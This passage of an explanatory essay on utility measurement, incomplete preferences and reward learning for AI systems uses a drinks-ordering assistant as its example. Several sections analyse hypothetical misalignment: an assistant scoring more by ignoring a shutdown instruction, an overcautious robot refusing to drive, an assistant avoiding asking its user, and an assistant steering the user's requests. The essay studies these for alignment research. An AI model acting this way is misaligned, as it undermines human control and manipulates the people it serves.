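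Cal's case somewhat weakens this defence. A hedonist may be unsure how to compare the sizes of two pleasures and still be certain that identical pleasures do Ann and Cal equal good. If we define the sizes by the gambles each person would take, that belief becomes false. Greaves can avoid this, because she starts from a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for a person, not by what the person prefers, and that ranking could be the same for Ann and Cal. But then the assistant cannot discover the ranking by asking Cal which gambles he would take.

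### Measuring improvements without gambles

The programmer could instead ask directly which of two improvements is larger and build an interval scale of welfare from the answers. Measurement theorists call a ranking of improvements by size a difference order.

Ann's utility for water is 4, so on the scale derived from her gambles, the step from nothing to water is exactly as large as the step from a soft drink to a beer. She is also indifferent between a coin toss for water or a soft drink and one for nothing or a beer, since both have an average utility of 5. If she judges the two improvements equal when asked directly, both methods give the same result for her. Cal might also judge them equal, but prefer the toss for water or a soft drink because it cannot leave him with nothing. On the scale derived from his gambles, the step from nothing to water would then be the larger one. Fleurbaey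 and Mongin discuss an axiom that would rule out such disagreement, but object that using it to defend Harsanyi assumes almost exactly what he needs to show.

Direct judgements also raise a problem of evidence. Dietrich notes that choices reveal only part of a difference order, so the rest must come from another source, such as people's own reports. Sen was content to rely on introspection. Greaves replies that feeling able to introspect an answer doesn't show that the question is meaningful. But she also rejects the demand that every concept come with its own measurement procedure, because even "mass" in Newtonian physics would fail it.

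Dietrich tries to learn about welfare without asking anyone to compare improvements. He assumes that a person's attitude to risks in welfare stays constant as welfare rises. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4 for certain. This assumption allows for caution, which Bernoulli's hypothesis does not, but we must still determine the degree of caution as well as the zero and the unit. Every row of the table above is still possible for Ann and Cal.

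Health economists use several methods to value states of health, usually on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In a standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with back pain for certain and a treatment that either cures her or kills her. If she is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 0.9, her state gets a value of 0.9. In a time trade-off, she says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the pain, and an answer of seven gives 0.7. On a rating scale, she marks her state on a line between death and full health. These methods commonly give different values for the same state, and the standard gamble tends to give the highest.

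Suppose a year with back pain is in fact 0.8 times as good for her as a year in full health. Caution about the risk of death could raise her answer to the gamble to 0.9. The time trade-off involves no risk, but her answer depends on how much she values later years. If years six to ten count half as much for her as the first five, ten years with the pain are worth 0.8 × (5 + 2.5) = 6. Seven years in full health are also worth 5 + 1 = 6, so the trade-off gives 0.7. Curing her pain then gains 0.1 per year according to the gamble and 0.3 according to the trade-off. A health service comparing that cure with other treatments would value it three times as highly if it used the trade-off.

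### Building Cal's caution into an objective

A designer who finds utilities by asking about gambles builds the person's attitude to risk into the objective, which is usually what the designer wants for choices under risk. If there is a 0.7 chance that the beer is in stock, Cal's utilities give an average of 7 for trying and 8 for the soft drink, so the assistant orders the soft drink, as he would wish. If the programmer had entered 6 for the soft drink because Cal enjoys it as much as Ann does, the assistant would have tried for the beer. The programmer should not add a further safety margin. At a 0.85 chance of beer, Cal wants to try, and trying scores 8.5 against 8 for the soft drink. If the program also takes 10 per cent off the score of any uncertain order, trying scores only 7.65 and he gets the soft drink.

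Adding the same numbers can lead to the wrong choice when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the assistant is planning four evenings for Cal, and can order either a soft drink every evening or beer on three evenings and nothing on the fourth. His gamble utilities add up to 32 for the first plan and 30 for the second, so a program that adds them chooses the soft drinks. But if a soft drink gives him a welfare of 6, and his welfare adds up over the evenings, the welfare totals are 24 and 30, and the second plan is better for him. The program chooses the soft drinks because Cal's gamble utilities reflect his caution about risk, even though neither plan involves any. The programmer would do better to ask Cal which plan he prefers.

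## Outcomes that differ in kind and may not be rankable

Ann has so far been able to rank every drink, as the axiom of completeness requires. But suppose the friend who has given up drinking joins her this evening. She would still enjoy a beer more than a soft drink, but having a soft drink would keep him company. When the assistant asks which she wants, she can't say, because she prefers neither to the other. A programmer could correctly give both drinks the same utility if Ann were indifferent between them. If she isn't, no single number for each drink can describe her preferences.

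### Three claims that are easily confused

People who say that enjoyment and friendship can't be compared may mean that the two have no common unit, which is the literal sense of incommensurability. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Berlin's view to AI and concludes that there are no correct weights for engineers to assign to such values.

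Spizzirri also infers that no utility function could represent human values completely, but this inference needs further argument. A shopper can rank baskets of apples and oranges without converting oranges into apples. If she can rank all the baskets in the shop consistently, a utility function can represent her ranking. Wang (2025) gives an extreme example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are good in very different ways, but the choice between them is easy.

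A stronger claim is that some options can't be ranked at all, because neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is called incomparability, and it violates the completeness axiom. Many philosophers, including Wang, also call it "incommensurability", which helps explain why people confuse it with the lack of a common unit.

Some people who say that outcomes differ in kind mean that one value outranks any amount of another, so the two have no finite exchange rate. Suppose Ann is choosing between a beer and a soft drink before driving her friend to the station, as she promised, and no drink could make up for his missing the train. She prefers the beer if both drinks leave her on time, but the soft drink if queueing for the beer carries any risk of making them late. This breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some lottery between "beer and on time" and "late" to be exactly as good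 to her as "soft drink and on time". Any chance of being late makes the lottery worse than the soft drink, and with no such chance the lottery gives her the beer for certain, which is better. Ann can still rank every pair of options, so her preferences are complete.

To represent this ranking, a programmer needs a list of two numbers for each option. The program compares the chance of being on time first, and looks at the drink only if the chances are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if the first letters match. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend such lists for AI systems that have to obey an instruction to shut down. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if no number of smaller gains ever adds up to a larger one.)

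The drinks assistant illustrates their reasoning. Suppose the programmer gives it a bonus of 100 for shutting down when told. If it expects to order eleven more beers, worth 10 each, it would score more by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of orders needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of orders, but then an obedient assistant would score infinity whether it had ordered a beer or a soft drink, so the score could no longer guide its choice of drinks. A list of two numbers avoids both problems.

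However, the list causes trouble under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think a shutdown instruction is safer to rank first because it is clear and its consequences are easier to manage. But if ordering one drink made the assistant even slightly more likely to miss an instruction than ordering another, the assistant would have to choose on that basis alone, and Ann's tastes would hardly ever affect the choice.

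### The small-improvement argument

Suppose there is no train to catch, and Ann simply can't choose between the beer and the soft drink. To find out whether she is indifferent, the assistant can make one of the drinks slightly better. Wang credits this test to Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz. Say the bar has a promotion that pays 50 cents to anyone who orders a soft drink. The argument then runs as follows:

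1. Ann prefers neither the beer nor the plain soft drink to the other.
2. She prefers the soft drink with 50 cents to the plain soft drink.
3. If she were indifferent between the beer and the plain soft drink, she would prefer the soft drink with 50 cents to the beer, by transitivity.
4. She doesn't. With the 50 cents included, she still can't choose.
5. So she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

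Wang applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. A slightly better prospect of being useful in the war would not have settled the matter for him, as it should have if he had been indifferent between the two options.

The improvement must not change what the choice means. Raz noted that many people refuse on principle to trade friendship for money. If the 50 cents looked like a payment for keeping her friend company, Ann might reject it, and step 2 would fail. The promotion avoids this problem because it is open to every customer.

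### Why 50 cents might not settle it

Ordinary uncertainty about which drink would make for the better evening doesn't explain Ann's answers. Suppose she thinks the beer and the soft drink are equally likely to turn out better by 2 units. Her expected gain from choosing either one over the other is zero, so 50 cents should tip her towards the soft drink if it is worth half a unit to her. Wang adds that Sartre's student could have known exactly what would follow from each option and still have found the choice hard. A minority of philosophers reply that he would still not have known how much each consideration matters. They may be right, but if Ann can't put probabilities on such things, she may still have no preference between the drinks, and the assistant is trying to follow her preferences.

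Ann may also be bad at noticing small differences in utility. In one model that Benavoli and colleagues consider, a person has a single utility function but can rank two options only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. If Ann's threshold is 1 and both drinks are worth 8 to her this evening, she can't rank them, and adding 50 cents, worth half a unit, to the soft drink doesn't help. But the same threshold would also stop her from preferring the soft drink plus 50 cents to the soft drink alone, which she does without hesitation. To explain all her answers, the threshold would have to be larger for options that differ in kind.

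John Broome has argued since the 1990s that such cases involve vagueness rather than incomparability. Just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that the beer is better than the soft drink. His argument against incomparability considers what happens as the promotion pays more. At 50 cents Ann can't choose, and at $5 the soft drink is clearly better, but there is presumably no sharp point at which it becomes better. If the drinks were incomparable at lower sums, there would be sums in between at which it was false that the beer was better, but neither true nor false that the soft drink was. Broome thinks this is impossible, because the soft drink would then have the stronger claim to be better, and that would be enough to make it better. He concludes that it is vague which drink is better throughout the range in which Ann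 can't choose. Critics deny that having the stronger claim to be better makes something better.

Raz accepts the result of the test and holds that neither option is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison between them is true. He thinks Ann's reasons permit either choice, so she may take whichever she feels like.

Ruth Chang agrees that neither drink is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be compared. Suppose the soft drink were flat and warm and the friend were about to leave. The beer would clearly be better. We can improve the soft drink in tiny steps, making it a little colder or letting the friend stay another minute. Chang holds that no such step could make two comparable options incomparable. If so, a good soft drink is also comparable with the beer. Since it is not better, worse or equal, she says the two must be related in a fourth way, which she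 calls parity. Her argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, and a critic can object that many small steps may together make the options incomparable.

According to Wang, Chang thinks that options on a par are in the same "neighbourhood" of value but have no precise rate of exchange, and that picking one arbitrarily is never entirely permissible. Wang disagrees about minor choices, and thinks that someone who can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona may toss a coin, though Sartre's student should not.

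The assistant doesn't need to settle this debate, but the explanations call for different responses. If Ann only lacks information, the assistant could help by telling her how long her friend plans to stay. If she already knows everything relevant, more facts won't help, and it has to order in some other way.

### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Suppose Ann thinks it reasonable to give most weight to her enjoyment this evening, and also reasonable to give more weight to her friend's company. Each weighting gives a complete ranking of the drinks. The enjoyment function below uses her ordinary utilities.

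| | Nothing | Soft drink | Soft drink and 50 cents | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment function | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Company function | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | 7 |

Ann prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both functions. She therefore prefers either drink to nothing, and the soft drink with 50 cents to the plain soft drink. She has no preference between the beer and the soft drink, because the beer scores 4 higher on the enjoyment function and the soft drink scores 2 higher on the company function. If each dollar adds one unit on both functions, adding 50 cents to the soft drink cuts the beer's lead on the enjoyment function to 3.5, so she still has no preference. She would prefer the soft drink only if it came with more than $4, or the beer only if it came with more than $2.

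The same rule applies to gambles. With her friend there, Ann prefers a guaranteed soft drink to a gamble between beer and nothing if the chance of beer is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the gamble scores higher on the enjoyment function but never on the company function, so she has no preference, even when the beer is guaranteed. Her answer is therefore a range of probabilities instead of the single one she gives on ordinary evenings.

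The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that this representation is general, at least for a finite number of outcomes. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents those preferences, even if they are incomplete. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

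The method also does not need a common unit for enjoyment and company. The program only checks which option scores higher on each function and never adds scores from different functions, so multiplying every company score by 10 would leave Ann's preferences unchanged.

Wang takes a similar idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who model options as incomparable when more than one ranking of them is permissible. They compare a person's permissible rankings to jurors inside her head who disagree. Wang suggests that an AI system could contain several reward models with slightly different weights. The system would choose an option if every model scored it highest, and otherwise register a hard choice. Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it.

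With more than two options, the programmer has to decide what counts as an acceptable choice. Suppose the bar also sells shandy, a mix of beer and lemonade, which scores 7.5 on both functions. Under one rule, an option is acceptable unless another option scores higher on both functions, so shandy is acceptable. Under a stricter rule, an option must score highest on at least one function, which shandy does not. The stricter rule seems better here, because tossing a coin between the beer and the soft drink gives an average of 8 on both functions, more than shandy's 7.5. Benavoli and colleagues discuss both rules.

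They also show that software can learn more than one utility function from choices. In their simulation, a person has two hidden functions and may select several acceptable options from a set. The person picks an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 on the two functions over one that scores 7.25 and 1.79. When the alternative scores 9.1 and 8.88, the person keeps both, because each option scores higher on one function. From 100 such choices, the software recovered both functions, apart from differences that would not have affected the choices. However, the simulated person could keep both options, whereas an ordering history usually records only the drink someone bought.

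### A money pump without a cycle

Defenders of completeness argue that people with incomplete preferences can lose money for nothing, even if their preferences don't run in a circle as in the earlier money pump. Suppose Ann has ordered the soft drink and is due to receive her 50 cents. A waiter offers to change the order to a beer. She doesn't prefer the soft drink with 50 cents to the beer, so her preferences permit her to accept, and she does. He then offers to change the beer back to a soft drink, but without the 50 cents, because the promotion has just ended. She doesn't prefer the beer to a plain soft drink, so she accepts again. She now has only the soft drink, which she ranks below the soft drink with 50 cents.

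With cyclic preferences she wanted to make each trade, but here her preferences also allowed her to refuse, so the argument shows only that they permit her to lose money. Defenders of completeness think this is bad enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits the fullest version of the argument to Johan Gustafsson, who then relies on completeness to defend the other axioms of expected-utility theory. If his argument for completeness fails, those defences are in doubt too.

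Elliott Thornley replies that Ann can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. When she took the beer, she turned down the soft drink with 50 cents, so she should refuse the plain soft drink and keep the beer. Sami Petersen has developed this idea into a formal rule for making a series of choices, which protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

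The rule makes Ann's choice depend on the past. Suppose another customer has the same preferences but ordered a beer first. The waiter offers both of them a plain soft drink in exchange for their beer. The other customer may accept and Ann may not, although they have the same drink, preferences and offer. Gustafsson rejects such differences because he thinks a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of Thornley's and Petersen's replies is a reason to doubt his principle.

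Their position seems stronger in Ann's case. If she remembers what she gave up, she can easily avoid a sure loss, and an assistant acting for her needs only a list of the options it has declined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences could be extended into a complete and coherent ranking, which is weaker than requiring completeness. Ann's preferences meet this requirement, since either of her two utility functions would give such a ranking.

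### What a single choice reveals

If Ann has incomplete preferences, her ordering history is harder to interpret. Suppose the bar is busy, the assistant tells her to choose, and she orders a beer. Wang describes three possible explanations. She may have preferred the beer all along, she may have had no preference and picked it arbitrarily, or she may have come to prefer it after thinking about the evening and deciding that her friend wouldn't mind.

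The record is the same in all three cases, but each has different implications for what the assistant should order next time. If Ann preferred the beer all along, the assistant should order it again when her friend comes. If she picked arbitrarily, it has learned almost nothing about which drink to order. If she made up her mind, it should order the beer from now on and disregard what she chose on such evenings before.

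Wang concludes that behaviour alone can't distinguish incommensurability, indifference and uncertainty. Researchers could add an "incommensurable" button to their surveys, but Wang doubts that most people could tell incommensurability from the other two. A programmer could avoid the technical term by asking a follow-up question, such as whether 50 cents would settle the choice. Repeated choices would also help a little, because if Ann were indifferent, a small payment should lead her to choose the soft drink every time.

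Benavoli and colleagues model the choices of a person who has two utility functions and must still pick one option. The person takes a weighted average of the functions, but the weight varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. Ann would choose the beer whenever the weight on her enjoyment function was above one third. If every weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely, she would choose it 67 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent if the soft drink came with 50 cents. An assistant that assumed a single utility function would treat her reversals as mistakes.

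This matters in an assistance game, a model in which a machine's only objective is a person's utility, which she knows and the machine has to learn. In a version by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine can act at once, do nothing, or ask the person, who can let it go ahead or switch it off. If the person never makes mistakes, and asking doesn't itself reduce her utility, the machine has no reason to avoid asking. If she does make mistakes and the machine is certain of her utilities, it does better by not asking.

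Suppose the assistant is certain that both functions deserve equal weight, so that the beer is worth 8.5 to Ann and the soft drink 7.5. If it orders the beer without asking, it scores 8.5. If it asks, she chooses the soft drink a third of the time, and the average score falls to 8.17. The assistant therefore has a reason not to ask her, even though she makes no mistake when she chooses the soft drink.

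The reversals do follow a pattern that a programmer could look for. If the weight varies only a little, Benavoli and colleagues show that the apparent noise in choosing between *x* and *y* is proportional to

|(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*)) − (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*y*))|.

For the beer and the soft drink, this is |4 − (−2)| = 6. For the soft drink with and without 50 cents, it is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, so Ann never reverses that choice. A model that assumes the same amount of noise for every pair of options would not capture this difference. A person with complete preferences might also find options of different kinds harder to judge, so the pattern is not conclusive evidence of incomplete preferences.

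Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that neither option is better, and giving the machine a separate payoff for each utility function. They prove that, if the person makes no mistakes, asking is then never worse on all the functions together than acting immediately or doing nothing. But acting immediately may not be worse on all of them either, so the machine may have no reason to prefer asking. Their model also assumes that the person keeps the default option unless the proposal is better. So if Ann finds neither a beer nor a soft drink better, whoever sets the default decides which one she gets.

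### What the designer still has to decide

A programmer who keeps a set of utility functions can at least rule out options that nobody should want. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US data to simulate hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. They compared deaths, differences in access between regions and the distances organs traveled, among other results. The researchers could rule out some policies because they did worse than others in every respect. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers, since improving one result would have made another worse.

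The assistant still has to choose a drink for Ann. Spizzirri argues that it then has only three options: weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. He regards an arbitrary choice as giving up on alignment. That seems right if the values at stake are freedom of expression and users' safety, as in his example of content moderation. But if Ann is happy for the assistant to toss a coin, an arbitrary choice is aligned with what she wants. The programmer also has to choose which functions go into the set, and this affects which choices look hard. Ann's choice would never have looked hard if the set contained only the enjoyment function, and nearly every choice would look hard if it contained enough unusual functions.

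Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also leave the AI system's own preferences incomplete. Suppose the assistant scores 10 for serving Ann a beer when she asks for one and 6 for serving her a soft drink when she asks for that. It follows her instructions, but it scores more if it talks her into asking for beer. They propose a system that ranks outcomes fully within each request but has no preference between outcomes that follow different requests. Such a system would have no reason either to steer her or to avoid steering her, so the programmer might still need a separate rule against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

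The assistant could ask Ann, which respects the fact that the choice is hers, but she may have no preference to report. The question could lead her to form one, in which case the assistant has helped to create the preference it then satisfies, and the wording of the question may influence which preference she forms. Wang notes that asking is also impossible in some settings, since a self-driving car can't ask its passenger about every difficult trade-off. Designers could instead let the system settle hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people do when they rethink their priorities. Wang is wary of this because the system may change its objectives in ways that nobody wanted.

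Developers can also write their objectives in words. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describe how each company wants its models to behave. Written objectives can include reasons and exceptions that a table of utilities leaves out, and can specify what the system should do when a choice is hard, such as ask the user or explain both sides.

Spizzirri objects that principles still have to be applied to cases. His objection is to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. He argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between the two. Training then gives the model some way of balancing them, which nobody chose explicitly and which is hard to inspect. He thinks written principles are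 worse in this respect than numerical weights, which people can at least read.

A longer document can reduce this problem by ranking its principles. If the ranking is strict, the system may give up a great deal of one value to avoid a tiny risk to another, like the robot that refuses to drive. If the ranking holds only in general, the system still needs judgement to recognise the exceptions. Ann's programmer might write: "When her friend is there, ask her which drink she wants. If there is no time to ask, order the soft drink." This is clearer than a pair of utility functions, and the assistant can act on it. But the programmer chose the soft drink as the fallback, though nothing in Ann's preferences favoured it over the beer.

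## Learning a utility function from one agent's choices

The programmer asked Ann about gambles, but developers who train reward models rarely ask annotators about them. They usually record only which of two answers an annotator chose. If a reward model's scores contain any information beyond a ranking, that information must come from the developers' assumptions about how people choose.

### Scores from inconsistent choices

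If Ann always chooses the beer over the soft drink and the soft drink over nothing, her orders reveal her ranking and no more. But suppose her choices vary. She takes the beer over the soft drink on 73 evenings out of 100, and the soft drink over nothing on 82. It is tempting to infer that the step from nothing to a soft drink is the larger one, because she less often chooses against it. The Bradley–Terry model makes this inference precise. It gives each option a score r and assumes that

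P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, Ann chooses each option half the time. If A leads by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 5, she chooses it more than 99 per cent of the time. Solving the formula for A's lead gives ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to A.

To fit the model, the software starts with arbitrary scores and works out how probable they make each recorded choice. It then adjusts the scores to make the whole record as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected). If Ann chose the beer on 73 evenings out of 100, the best lead is about 1, because the formula then gives 73 per cent. In a reward model, a neural network computes each score from the request and the answer, and the software adjusts the network instead of a list of scores. Similar answers then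 get similar scores, so the network can learn from pairs that annotators compared only once.

Now suppose a loud band plays on some evenings. Ann likes the drinks as much as before, but she chooses less carefully.

| | Quiet evenings | Evenings with the band |
|---|---|---|
| Beer chosen over soft drink | 73% | 62% |
| Soft drink chosen over nothing | 82% | 68% |
| Beer chosen over nothing | 92% | 78% |
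| Scores for nothing, soft drink, beer | 0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 0.75, 1.25 |

The band halves Ann's scores because their unit is choice noise, the randomness in her choices between the same two drinks. The step from nothing to a soft drink is still one and a half times the step from a soft drink to a beer, as it was in her gambles, but only because the example makes it so. The formula does not connect how often Ann picks a drink with the chances she would accept to get it.

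The method fails if Ann's choices contain no noise. When she always picks the same option, a larger lead in score for that option always makes her record of choices more probable, so the software keeps increasing the lead until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it. The size of the lead then depends on the training procedure and not on Ann.

A programmer can check whether the formula fits Ann's choices. Leads add up, so the percentages for the first two pairs in the table imply the percentage for the third. Suppose instead that Ann has no doubts about the drinks but presses the wrong button one time in ten. She will then get the better drink 90 per cent of the time in all three pairs. The first two pairs each give a lead of 2.2, so the formula predicts that she will get beer over nothing nearly 99 per cent of the time. The formula therefore does not fit her mistakes, which are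 no evidence of how much she prefers one drink to another.

Language models raise a further difficulty because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those answers unchanged, so the scores fit the data exactly as well as before. A poem that scores 3 therefore need not be better than a medical answer that scores 1. Chess ratings, which rest on much the same formula, have the same problem. If two clubs never play each other, a rating of 1,800 in one may mean the same as 1,500 in the other, and games within each club cannot reveal this.

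This rarely matters in training, since the system usually can't choose which prompts it receives. It does matter if the assistant can talk Ann into making a different request, or if developers send every answer that scores below 2 to a human checker, whatever the prompt.

### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Long before researchers trained language models on comparisons, they met a similar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so.

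Some reward functions in this set don't explain Ann's choices at all. If every outcome has a reward of 0, whatever Ann orders is optimal. Martin's lecture slides, *Lecture6 IRL*, note that any constant reward has this effect, and that multiplying all rewards by 5 also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Changing when rewards arrive can leave it unchanged too. For example, the programmer could give the assistant a point for joining the queue and take the point away when it leaves, and its best plan for getting Ann a drink would be the same. Engineers call such changes shaping.

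Martin lists some common remedies, such as preferring reward functions with few non-zero entries or fixing their scale by a rule. These let the software select one reward function from the set, but they provide no new information about Ann.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between whole sequences of actions. For each kind, they worked out which changes to the reward function would leave the data equally likely. Even unlimited data of that kind can't rule out these changes. They then asked which of the changes matter for how the developer plans to use the reward.

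For example, Ann's ranking is enough for the assistant if every order is certain to arrive, but not if the beer may have run out. In that case, more reports that she prefers beer won't help, because the assistant needs a different kind of data.

### Two models that comparisons cannot rank

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that the usual training data for language models has this defect. Suppose Ann will use one of two versions of the assistant on a single evening, equally likely to be a Friday or a Saturday. Version A orders a beer on Fridays and nothing on Saturdays, while version B orders a soft drink on either day. When the programmer asks her about each day separately, Ann prefers the beer to the soft drink on Fridays and the soft drink to nothing on Saturdays.

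Ann's utilities are 0, 6 and 10, so version A averages 5 for her and version B averages 6, and she prefers version B. Another customer ranks the drinks as Ann does but has a utility of only 3 for the soft drink. Version A still averages 5 for this customer, but version B averages 3, so this customer prefers version A. Both customers give the same answers to every question about the separate days, so any method that uses only those answers must recommend the same version to both and will be wrong about one of them.

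Whitfill and Slocum's proof has the same structure. They assume that a developer's preferences between whole language models satisfy the four axioms of expected-utility theory. A known theorem about choice under uncertainty then applies, with prompts in place of possible states of the world and answers in place of outcomes. It implies that the developer ranks models by

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that model π gives answer y to prompt x. Adding a separate constant to r for each prompt changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all of r by one positive number. But the differences in r must use the same unit for every prompt, because the sum trades a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

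The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. It also uses two possible preferences that agree about which answer is better on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so they favour different models. Both preferences produce the same comparison data, so an algorithm that learns from those data selects the same model in both cases, even though one of the preferences ranks the other model higher.

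A developer could avoid the problem if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this happens in practice. They tracked the error on 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27 per cent of the examples rose. Some of those increases may be ordinary fluctuation, though it would be surprising if training never helped one prompt at another's expense.

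The proof treats each comparison as a yes or no, but the Bradley–Terry model also estimates the strength of a preference from noise in people's choices. Whitfill and Slocum therefore argue against that model separately, with a persuasive example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If annotators choose the better answer 99 per cent of the time in both cases, the formula scores it 4.6 higher than the worse answer each time.

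Suppose one model corrects the medical advice and another improves the style of two other answers, and annotators are equally sure that each of the three changes is an improvement. The Bradley–Terry scores favour the second model by 9.2 to 4.6. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, so the first model should win by 100 to 0.4. The formula fails because choice noise measures how easily people can tell which answer is better, rather than how much better it is. A wrong dose that only a pharmacist would notice might split annotators almost evenly, and the formula would then treat correcting it as less important than correcting the spelling.

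### Asking annotators what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If someone would pay w to go from answer y to answer y′, the software chooses scores that minimise the squared error between r(x, y′) − r(x, y) and w. Because the amounts are all in money, they have a common unit across prompts, which comparisons lack. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given accurate amounts for every pair of answers to every prompt, the method always selects the most preferred of the available models.

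In a trial of this method, five hired annotators, some undergraduates and some freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements about answers from existing datasets. Giving an amount took the annotators roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing. Some of the amounts seem sensible. An annotator gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer to a question about data structures, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

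Their first experiment tested the main claim directly. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could judge each model as a whole, and compared the annotator's judgements with the models that each training method favoured. Over 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, against 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods favoured different models, the payment method chose a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other 44 times, and DPO did so 16 times, a difference of 28 cases. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that gave promising results, which is a reason to replicate the experiment.

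A second experiment used simulated judgements, with exact differences in reward in place of payments. The resulting model's average reward was 50 per cent higher than that of a model trained by DPO. This indicates how much perfect information about the strength of preferences could help, but it does not show how much human payments help.

The third experiment used a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the real judgements. The first five rows below show how often each method favoured the answer the annotator preferred.

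| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by what the annotator would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as another language model rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

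These results match the theory's prediction. Training on payments barely changed how many comparisons the model got right, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style. The evidence is thin, though. Both methods are close to chance across all the comparisons, and the gain on Arena-Hard is only 2.1 percentage points, or about 55 per cent in relative terms. Whitfill and Slocum report standard errors for the first experiment but not for these figures, and changing one training setting affected the results much more than the choice of method did. The annotators also agreed with one another only about 67 per cent of the time on a separate set of comparisons.

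The method also depends on what an annotator means by an amount. Whitfill and Slocum say that $5 "is really worth 5 times more than $1", which is true if each dollar matters equally to the person paying. Economists call this assumption quasi-linearity. It fails for Ann, who would pay at most $3.50 for a soft drink and $5 for a beer, although her utilities for them are 6 and 10. An assistant that used her prices as utilities would try for the beer only if the chance of getting it was above 0.7 (3.5/5). Her choices between gambles imply a threshold of 0.6. If the chance was 0.65, the assistant would order the soft drink even though she would want it to try for the beer.

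For someone with plenty of money, five dollars probably provides about five times as much utility as one dollar. Assuming that utility is proportional to money is least safe when a grave error has to outweigh hundreds of small ones, which is the case where Whitfill and Slocum most need the assumption. An annotator who would pay 20 cents for better style might have to offer $100 for correct medical advice, and her offer may then be limited by her bank balance rather than by the importance of the advice.

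The payments in the study were hypothetical, so a tight budget may not have restrained the annotators, but it is also less clear what their amounts meant. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. They also let annotators use a second scale, where a reference improvement counted as 1, and combined both kinds of answer in the final dataset. They divided each annotator's amounts by a measure of how spread out those amounts were, which changes the unit but can't correct for some dollars mattering more than others.

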